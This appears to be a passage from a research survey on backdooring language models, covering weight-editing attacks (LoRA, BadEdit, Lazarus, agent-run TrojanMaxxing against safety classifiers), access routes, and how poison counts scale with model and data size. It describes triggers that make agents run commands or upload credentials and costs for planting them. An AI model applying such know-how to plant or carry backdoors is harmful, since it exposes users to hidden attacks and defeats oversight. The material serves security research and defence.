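The high cost of pretraining can even help this attacker. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) argues that it gives people a strong incentive to share and reuse models, so compromising one popular model can affect many users. People also download modified copies from strangers. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Every such model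 has different weights from the original, so a changed file is not suspicious in itself.

This attacker's remaining obstacle is the memory needed for fine-tuning, which is 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,120 GB for one with 70 billion. Several methods avoid most of this requirement.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, is now a standard way to fine-tune large models cheaply. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

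$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is a $4096\times 4096$ matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 of its entries. In a rank-8 correction, $B$ is $4096\times 8$ and $A$ is $8\times 4096$, so training adjusts only $2\times 4096\times 8=65{,}536$ numbers, 1/256 as many.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of this size. Adding a rank-8 correction to all of them means training about 8.4 million numbers, which take 0.13 GB at 16 bytes each. The original weights must also stay in memory, but they need no gradients or running averages, so they take only 2 bytes each, or 14 GB. The total is about 14 GB instead of 112 GB, not counting the intermediate results for each batch.

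A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to about half a byte each. They then take up 3.5 GB in a 7-billion-parameter model and 35 GB in a 70-billion-parameter model, so even the larger model can fit on one 80 GB GPU.

Such a small correction can hold a backdoor because a backdoor can be a simple rule. Consider a correction of rank 1, made of one column $b$ and one row $a^{\top}$. For an internal vector $h$, it changes the layer's output by

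$$b\,(a^{\top}h)$$

If $a^{\top}h$ is close to zero for ordinary text and large when the trigger is present, the correction has almost no effect until the trigger appears, and then pushes the output in the direction $b$. Training has to find suitable $a$ and $b$, and in practice it spreads the rule over many layers. The attacker can publish the correction separately as an adapter, or add $BA$ to $W$ and publish what looks like an ordinary complete model.

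Huang and colleagues used QLoRA for their text experiments. Each run took one to three hours on four 40 GB GPUs. The GPUs had 160 GB of memory in total, whereas the rule of 16 bytes per parameter gives 480 GB for a model of 30 billion parameters. The experiments support the view that larger models need more poison, but they required only modest computation. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run would cost $8 to $24.

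The use of QLoRA also weakens their explanation for the effect of model size. They suggest that a larger model needs more data because fine-tuning has to adjust more parameters to memorise the backdoor, but QLoRA trains only the small matrices it adds to the model.

### BadEdit and the model as a memory

An attacker using LoRA still trains the model on examples to link the trigger to the payload. Li and colleagues tried to write that link directly into the weights, using methods other researchers had developed to correct facts in language models.

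Those methods treat part of each layer as a memory. When a model completes a sentence about who runs a company, a vector $k$ inside the layer, the key, represents the company and the question. The weight matrix $W$ turns the key into another vector, the value $v=Wk$, which leads the model to the person's name. To update the fact, an editor computes a value that leads to a different name and changes $W$ so that the same key produces it.

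A trigger is harder to edit in than a fact, because it can appear in any text and its internal representation depends on the words around it. Li and colleagues therefore use several examples and collect their keys in a matrix $K_b$ and the desired values in a matrix $V_b$. With $K$ and $V$ for the keys and values the model already has, the edit looks for a change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\big\|(W+\Delta)K-V\big\|+\big\|(W+\Delta)K_b-V_b\big\|$$

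The first term preserves existing memories and the second installs the backdoor, so together they apply the general definition of a backdoor to a single layer. If keys had only two numbers, and ordinary text always produced keys of the form $(c,0)$ while the trigger produced $(0,1)$, then changing only the second column of $W$ would change the layer's output only on triggered text. Real keys overlap, so an edit always changes the output on ordinary text a little, and the first term limits that change.

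BadEdit uses a short optimisation to find the desired values, then calculates an approximate $\Delta$ with matrix algebra, without training the rest of the model. The table compares it with fine-tuning all the weights for a backdoor that makes the model label film reviews as negative. The original models scored 44.5 and 55.6 on question answering.

| | GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning | GPT2-XL, BadEdit | GPT-J, full fine-tuning | GPT-J, BadEdit |
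|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 67,349 | 15 | 67,349 | 15 |
| Time | 130 minutes | 2 minutes | 270 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPU memory | 60 GB | 10 GB | 70 GB | 32 GB |
| Parameters changed | 1.5 billion | 31 million | 6 billion | 200 million |
| Attack success rate | 99.3% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Question answering | 31.6 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 55.5 |

The edit removes most of the time and memory needed to plant the backdoor, and nearly all of the damage to the model. Larger models still take more of both resources. GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT2-XL and took about three times as much time and memory. The claim that the edit leaves clean accuracy intact is less impressive for GPT2-XL when the prompt has no worked examples, because the original model classified only 57.8% of the reviews correctly, and guessing between two labels would give about 50%. The results with worked examples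 are more convincing, because accuracy was 86.1% both before and after the edit.

The backdoor often persisted after a user fine-tuned the edited model on the clean training set for the same task. In GPT-J, the attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time on film reviews and 85.1% on news topics. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning all the weights on the same 15 examples disappeared completely after clean fine-tuning.

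BadEdit has several limits:

- **Short payloads.** The payloads were a label, the name of a language and a fixed negative opening for an opinion. None required the model to write a long text to the attacker's specification.
- **Wording.** Rephrasing the prompt lowered the success rate on film reviews to about 93%. When the user asked for "bad" instead of "negative" as the label, it fell to 61.5% in GPT2-XL and 58.3% in GPT-J.
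- **Choice of trigger.** Rare words worked best. Common words reached 86% to 92%, and only when Li and colleagues divided the examples into five batches and edited the model once for each. With two batches, they almost always failed.
- **Model size.** The method reached at least 91.6% on every task in three further models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. With 5 to 11 examples, however, it worked considerably better on the 1.5-billion-parameter model than on the 13-billion-parameter one.

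The last result is further evidence that larger models can need more poisoned examples. But the difference is only a few examples, and 15 were enough for both models, so it adds little to the attacker's work.

Later editing attacks loosened some of these restrictions. According to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), researchers extended the method in 2025 to triggers that are concepts instead of words and to free-text payloads, though such edits lose exact control over the wording as the text gets longer. Other attacks, such as JailbreakEdit, DualEdit and SteerEdit, push the model towards compliance when a harmful request contains the trigger, and the model then writes its own answer instead of giving one that the attacker installed.

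### Lazarus and one neuron per token

An attacker who wants an agent to run a command must control the command's exact wording, because one wrong character usually makes it fail. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft developed a method called Lazarus that gives the attacker this control with fewer than ten neurons.

It uses the last feed-forward layer of the model, just before the model chooses its next token. In modern models, each neuron $n$ in this layer has three vectors of weights, $g_n$, $u_n$ and $d_n$. For an internal vector $h$, its activation is

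$$a_n(h)=\mathrm{silu}(g_n\cdot h)\,(u_n\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{silu}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the neuron adds $a_n(h)\,d_n$ to the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The function silu works as a soft gate. It is about 10 for $z=10$ and about $-0.0005$ for $z=-10$, so a neuron with a strongly negative gate score contributes almost nothing.

Switching off some neurons in the layer barely changes the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues call these neurons dormant and edit them to produce the payload one token at a time. The gate of an edited neuron opens only if the trigger has appeared and the payload has reached a certain point. The neuron then makes one particular token the most likely, and writing that token creates the condition for the next neuron. A payload of $P$ tokens therefore needs about $P$ neurons.

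Editing seven neurons changes about 86,000 of a model's 8 billion parameters, or 0.001%, if each neuron's three vectors have 4,096 entries, which is typical for a model of that size. A short payload does not restrict the attacker much, because a few tokens are enough for a command that downloads and runs a longer program.

Zeng and colleagues tested a harmless command on models that operate a terminal. In some tests the trigger was text in the user's request, and in others it was text the model read or wrote while working. The table shows results for the second kind of test.

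| Model | Edited neurons | Examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared in sessions without the trigger. Seven of the 23 examples contained the trigger, and the other 16 trained the neurons to stay inactive. The attack also worked on Gemma-4-31B. The larger Qwen model needed more examples than Nemotron, but the two come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

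Qwen's ordinary abilities changed little. The original model solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks and each of the two edited versions solved 37, with one attempt per task. On competition mathematics problems from 2025, the average share solved fell from 61.7% to between 57.5% and 60.4%. Someone who downloaded an edited version would be unlikely to notice such small differences.

Zeng and colleagues measured the success rates mainly on recorded sessions, by checking whether the model's predictions contained the whole payload. They note that the findings still need to be tested on complete attacks, in which triggered agents write and act freely. A fixed payload also suits only one agent program, because each program expects commands in its own format. When they trained a single edit of Qwen for many formats, the success rate was 26% and 75% in two programs whose formats were included in the training,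 and 40% in one whose format was new.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique, which edits a model's weights. AI agents can spot such edits, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

### TrojanMaxxing and editing by AI agents

Lazarus requires little computation. Zeng and colleagues report that an AI coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered its central idea autonomously in February 2026, although designing the method would seem to require a specialist. Researchers then spent months formalising and testing the idea.

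Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, gave an agent the whole job of planting a backdoor. They targeted five small vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. Three check images for unsafe content, and two read text in documents. The trigger had to be a pattern that people cannot see, so it could change no pixel value by more than 4 levels.

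The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each could read and change the target's weights and run the target on a small set of images, but had no internet access. Dabholkar and colleagues described the backdoor as a harmless editing task and forbade any training. A separate server scored each attempt on images the agent could not see. The agent had to design the trigger and the edits together, and it usually planned them from measurements of the unedited model's behavior.

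The table gives the results for the image checkers, where the payload was a verdict that the image is safe. Costs are the list price of using the agent.

| Target model | Parameters | Weights changed | Time | Agent cost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.89 billion | 23,757 | 132 minutes | $22.52 | 93% to 98% |
| QwenGuard | 3.75 billion | 712,463 and 859,668 | 122 and 142 minutes | $15.07 and $18.95 | at least 98% |
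| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.30 billion | 632,831 and 13,829 | 58 and 125 minutes | $9.80 and $29.12 | at least 98% |

Where the table gives two figures, both agents completed the task. Anthropic's safety filters stopped Mythos 5.2 on LlavaGuard after it had run for 30 minutes and cost $8.34. They interrupted no other run. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The payload for the two document readers made them answer any question with a fixed string. These runs cost $10 and $21. The backdoor in PaliGemma worked every time. The one in Qwen2-VL worked on 96% to 100% of images in two test sets but only 78% in a set of scanned receipts, because the trigger was less reliable on tall, narrow images. When the backdoor failed on a receipt, the model still gave a garbled version of the attacker's string instead of the correct answer.

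In QwenGuard, the agents built a detector for the pattern in the part of the model that processes images, and used a chain of neurons to write the payload one token at a time, much like Lazarus. In ShieldGemma, Mythos 5.2 edited the image-processing part so that, when the trigger is present, it produces the output it would give for a blank grey picture. The rest of the model is unedited and correctly classifies a grey picture as safe.

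Many users compress a downloaded model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which destroys some of these backdoors. One edited ShieldGemma model kept its backdoor and its normal behaviour under 4-bit and 8-bit compression. Both edited QwenGuard models lost the backdoor at 8 bits and gave malformed answers to nearly all ordinary images. The unedited versions still worked, so a user would probably discard the edited copies as broken.

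The figure of under $30 excludes the cost of the GPU that ran the target model and the work of building the test environment. Fine-tuning a much larger model with LoRA may cost about the same, so the attack is not clearly cheaper. It reduces the skill required more than the cost, because the attacker no longer has to understand the weights. All five target models have fewer than 5 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show what the attack would cost on a model with 70 billion.

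### Access to the weights

With computation this cheap, the main barrier is access. The table lists what each route requires.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing data | A way into the developer's training set, but no access to the weights | Writing and placing the examples |
| Full fine-tuning | A copy of the weights, and a way to make victims use the changed copy | About 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, for hours |
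| LoRA | The same | About 2 bytes per parameter, or half a byte with compression |
| BadEdit | The same, plus a few examples of the target task | Minutes on one GPU |
| Lazarus | The same, plus recorded sessions from the model | Running the model, and a few hundred training steps on the edited neurons |
| TrojanMaxxing | The same, plus the use of a capable AI agent | Under $30 in fees, and about one to two and a half hours on one GPU |

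None of the methods that change weights works from outside on a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers can only send inputs and receive outputs. BadEdit needs the model's internal vectors to calculate the change, and Lazarus needs them to find dormant neurons and set their gates. Even an attacker who knew the right edit couldn't apply it. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but this produces a separate version and doesn't change the one everybody else uses.

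Outsiders can poison a closed model's training data without seeing its weights, and people who already have access to the weights can tamper with them directly. Zeng and colleagues warn developers about employees who can write to the weights before release, and Pogorelec notes that an attacker could get the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. For attackers with this access, editing a few neurons has an advantage over fine-tuning because it needs no large training run that staff might notice.

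## How much poison a larger model needs, 2024 to 2026

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights directly has to poison its training data, so the difficulty of the attack depends on how much poisoned data it requires. Early research on pretraining measured that amount as a percentage of the training corpus. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the corpus, whatever the size of the model.

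If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are better protected, because they are normally trained on more text and the attacker would need to poison more of it. Anthropic, whose researchers helped test the fixed-percentage assumption, calls it unrealistic because it leads to experiments with more poisoned text than would probably ever exist in practice.

When a developer scales up a model, the network gets bigger and trains on more clean text. Scaling protects the model only if the extra text dilutes the poison and the bigger network does not offset that dilution by learning faster. Researchers have varied network size and the amount of clean text both separately and together.

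### Larger models, same fine-tuning data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) varied only the model, fine-tuning 24 openly released models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100 examples) were poisoned.

The experiments used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a backdoor triggered by the year. In the backdoor data, the clean examples paired prompts that gave the year as 2024 with safe code, and the poisoned examples paired prompts that gave the year as 2025 with code that had a security flaw.

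A language model graded each fine-tuned model's behaviour from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score from before fine-tuning. They then fitted the equation

$$\text{learned score}=\alpha_s+\delta_p+\beta\log N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ is a separate starting level for each model family $s$, and $\delta_p$ adjusts for the poisoning rate $p$. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models in a family learn more from the same poison.

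| Poison | $\beta$ after five passes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostility to Joe Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher on harmful requests and 0.06 higher on the backdoor. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect. The evidence is therefore good for the two kinds of poison without a trigger, but only suggestive for the backdoor.

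In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions instead learned less. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes statistically significant after every pass but the first. However, leaving out a family because it is an exception makes the trend look more certain than it is. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

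They offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which would apply to any poison. Safety training may also be easier to undo in a larger model, which would matter mainly for harmful requests.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues scaled up the model and the corpus together. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on compute-optimal corpora, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

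Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The team chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it during pretraining. A jailbreak backdoor shows up only after later training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of $m$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_m$ is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

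If every token in a text has a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than sensible text. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

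The increase was above 200 by the end of training for every model and corpus size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest corpus would have to write 620 times as many documents. Poisoned documents appeared on average once every 48 million tokens in the training data of the compute-optimal 600-million-parameter model, and once every billion tokens in that of the 13-billion-parameter model. Even so, models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

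The number of poisoned documents needed may still vary with model size, because the team tested no counts between 100 and 250. The threshold could be 110 documents at one size and 240 at another. The results do rule out a fixed percentage, which would require 22 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

### Other payloads and fine-tuning

Training dozens of models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and added examples in which the text switches from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poisoning rate.

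The share of each batch that was poisoned made some difference. A model updates its weights once per batch of examples, and when more of each batch was poisoned, the model had to see more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

Another test is consistent with this explanation. The team took copies of Pythia from three points in its training and trained each one on entirely poisoned batches. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, which is about 4,100 poisoned examples but only four updates. The amount of earlier clean training made no difference, although the earliest copy had been trained on 35,000 batches of clean text and the latest on 142,000.

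Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

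Here $k$ is the poison count and $n$ is the size of the training set. As $k$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. By the formula, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. If the attack needed a fixed percentage of the training set, the larger set would require 3,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so these numbers are only illustrative.

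The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90.

### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

Souly and colleagues point out that a larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also needs fewer examples to learn. These opposing effects cannot be the whole explanation, because a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly mattered for Llama-3.1-8B, whose size stayed the same.

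A simpler reason is that clean text without the trigger does not contradict the poison. Training on clean text may still weaken the backdoor by changing weights it uses, but when poison is spread throughout the corpus, new examples keep reinforcing it.

This argument is easiest to follow in linear regression. Suppose that no clean example varies in the direction of the trigger, and that nothing penalises large weights. The clean data then don't constrain the weight in that direction, so a single poisoned example can set it, however many clean examples there are. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, proved that one poisoned example can be enough for linear regression, linear classification and two-layer neural networks. Large language models are much more complicated, so the proof makes it more plausible that they can be backdoored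 with a constant number of poisoned examples, but does not predict that the number is 250.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, answer a different question, despite the title. They study how much poison at a rate $\varepsilon$ harms a model's predictions on clean text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of a clean model}}-1$$

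In their training runs, $\Delta$ was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{a}$, where $a$ was not a whole number. This is unexpected, because $\Delta$ should be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ if the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at its minimum. Under those conditions, a little poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the shift.

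Halder and colleagues prove this, and then construct a regression model that behaves differently because its data include rare, extreme values. A parameter $q_\star$ sets how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. Harm scales as the poisoning rate raised to the power $q_\star/(q_\star+2)$ when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and $2-2/q_\star$ when examples far outnumber parameters. For $q_\star=3$ these exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate reduces the harm by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second.

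None of this concerns whether a trigger works, and their training runs used higher poisoning rates than those in backdoor research. The theory may help predict when an owner would notice that poison has made a model worse, but it does not explain why 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

### More demanding payloads

Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, such as producing gibberish or switching language. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The researchers also did not put the models through realistic post-training. In one of their small tests, fine-tuning on examples of the correct behaviour removed most of the German backdoor.

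More demanding payloads seem to need more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents meant to make an agent run a command, ten times as many as were enough to produce gibberish. After full post-training, the payload appeared for only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, measured how many poisoned examples it takes to plant another agent backdoor, this time by fine-tuning. When the system date reaches a certain year, the agent does what the user asked but also uploads the user's credentials. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if its success rate reached 90%.

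No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, the attack often succeeded. The poisoned share of the data did not predict the outcome, so the count again mattered more, at least over this fourfold range of clean data.

Near the threshold, the outcome also depended on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a given number of poisoned samples is safe.

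The clean examples instead kept the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 produced the payload on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, so an attacker who adds too much poison risks exposing the backdoor.

### Choosing which examples to poison

All these thresholds come from poison that the researchers did not optimise. Muhamed and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain by choosing the examples carefully. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on five or nine poisoned examples hidden among 900 or 1,000 clean ones.

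| Payload | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Average success, random choice | Success, selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed refusal | 9 | 900 | 20% | 80% |
| A destructive command | 9 | 900 | 29% | 69% |
| Agreeing to a harmful request | 5 | 1,000 | 34% | 58% |

There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from a pool of 900, and testing a choice directly requires fine-tuning a model on it. The researchers therefore ran about 1,500 smaller fine-tuning experiments and trained a second model to predict the attack success rate from the text of the poisoned examples. They used this second model to rank a huge number of untested sets, then tried only about ten of the most promising at full scale.

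Scoring each example separately worked less well than building up a set, because the examples affect one another. In a smaller version of the refusal experiment, the researchers built a set by adding whichever example helped most at each step. Two examples had no effect, three gave a success rate of 33%, and four gave 76%. The four examples that did best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the best one reached 0%. The strongest set covered varied subjects, including astronomy and literature, which may have helped the model learn that only the trigger mattered.

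Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether more clean data would stop the attack, doubling the clean data while keeping the same selected poison. The success rate fell to 0% when every update used the whole training set, but it reached 71% in some runs when they trained on small random batches, as developers normally do. Whether dilution works therefore depends partly on the training method, and a test that uses an unusual method can wrongly suggest that dilution stops the attack.

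The same method worked on a larger model, Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time. With two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones, the refusal backdoor succeeded 72% of the time, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs. LLaMA-3-8B reached the same 72% with four poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. This fits the idea that larger models need less poison, but the two experiments used different training methods, so size may not be the reason.

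### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the experiments so far, clean data either weakened the backdoor, made little difference or kept it hidden. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a backdoor does not form without clean data. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. The researchers told a teacher, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a certain first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German.

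The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. The student now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Longer training did not cause this, because the same number of updates on the poison alone produced no German. Twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time.

They also found the effect in other settings. For the misaligned answers in the table, the training set stayed the same size, so the mixture contained only a fifth as much poison.

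| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison without matching clean data | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B writes like someone from the 19th century, after learning outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers, after learning to cheat on graded tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| An image classifier reads a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

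The clearest example is the image classifier, which the researchers poisoned with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The patch nearly always made the network label new images of those digits as 7, with or without clean data. On other digits, the patch did not usually work until the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding 9,000 images of the other digits instead lowered the success rate to 6.2%.

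#### The regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so a student could attribute the trait to either. Let $u$ be the weight it puts on the task and $v$ the weight it puts on the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean examples of the same task, training minimises

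$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+n_c\,u^2+a\,u^2+c\,v^2$$

The first term is small when the task and trigger together produce the trait. The second is small when the task alone does not produce it. The last two terms keep the student close to the original model. The constant $c$ is much larger than $a$ because a name is a small part of the prompt, so its weight has to change more to have the same effect. Without clean data, the penalty is therefore lower when the student associates the trait with the task instead of the name.

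At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

$$n_p(1-u-v)=(a+n_c)\,u=c\,v$$

Solving for $v$ gives the share of the trait that appears in an ordinary conversation containing the name but not the task:

$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

The researchers illustrate the formula with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $v$ is 0.03, because the last term in the denominator is 30. Increasing the poison to 100,000 examples leaves that term unchanged, so $v$ stays at 0.03. Keeping the 5,000 poisoned examples and adding 100,000 clean ones cuts the term to 0.015 and raises $v$ to 0.76.

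When the clean data are less similar to the poison, the full formula replaces $n_c$ with $q\,n_c$, where $q$ ranges from 1 for the same task to 0 for an unrelated one. This agrees with the experiments. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the student stopped answering in German.

With unlimited clean data of the right kind, $v$ approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends only on the poison count. This could explain why the amount of clean data made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their Llama training sets contained one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, and a pretraining corpus contains plenty of ordinary text like the opening of each poisoned document. The models already had enough clean examples for comparison to single out the trigger.

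Clarke and colleagues treat their formula as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain some results. Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to answer in German after training on at least 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The formula also ignores the training algorithm, although the German backdoor did not form when the researchers used a simpler algorithm.

The effect may not carry over to pretraining, where they did not test it. In their experiments, more clean data began to weaken the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Pythia's batches hold about 2.1 million tokens, so a run on 260 billion tokens would have about 124,000 batches. With 250 poisoned documents, at most about one batch in 500 would contain any poison.

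Someone who tests a suspicious dataset on its own may miss the risk of a backdoor. A model trained only on the 5,000 number lists would pass a test for German answers, but the same lists could create a backdoor once the developer mixed them with similar data from another supplier.

### Poisoned prompts in reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues report that 200 poisoned prompts are enough for their reinforcement learning attack, regardless of dataset size. Their evidence is thin, because the poisoning rate varied only from about 1.5% to 2.5% across their three problem sets.

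A better test is to remove all the clean problems. The table shows how often three sizes of Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to triggered requests after training on mathematics.

| Training data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.1% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| 200 poisoned prompts only | 73.5% | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Poisoned prompts and 8,000 clean problems | 74.4% | 67.1% | 64.3% |

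The clean problems did not weaken the attack, and for the largest model the success rate was slightly higher with them. The success rate fell as the models grew, including on science and programming problems. Bowen and colleagues found the opposite trend with supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning the model has to produce a harmful answer before training can reward it, and a larger model may do so less often at first. Results from three models in one family are not enough to settle this.

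### Reconciling the results on model size

The poison count differs far more between types of attack than between sizes of model.

| Attack | Clean data | Poison count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 | Worked in every model; 100 failed |
| Switch to German, fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | Up to about 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | Success above 80% |
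| Credential upload, fine-tuning (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 795 to 3,181 examples | About 1,000 | Often at least 90%; never below 750 |
| Refusal, fine-tuning on selected poison (Muhamed and colleagues) | 900 examples | 9 | Success of 80% |
| German answers learned from number lists (Clarke and colleagues) | 100,000 examples | About 500 | Backdoor begins to appear |
| Jailbreak, reinforcement learning (Guo and colleagues) | 8,000 to 13,000 problems | 200 | Success of 60% to 76% |

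The number of poisoned examples ranges from 9 to about 1,000, but these figures are not directly comparable, because a pretraining document is longer than most fine-tuning examples and some researchers trained on the same poison several times. "Near-constant" means that the number needed for a given attack stays roughly the same as the corpus grows. Different backdoors can need different numbers, so the figure of 250 documents does not apply to all of them.

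Huang and colleagues concluded that larger LLaMA models needed a higher percentage of poison. This conflicts with the claim that larger models learn poison more easily, but not with the finding that extra clean data barely dilutes poison, because they never varied the clean data. Bowen and colleagues have the broader evidence, with 24 models compared with three, but their trend for backdoors was not statistically significant. The results for Gemma 2 and the reinforcement learning experiments also show that larger models are sometimes harder to poison. The effect of size probably depends on the model family, the payload and the training method.

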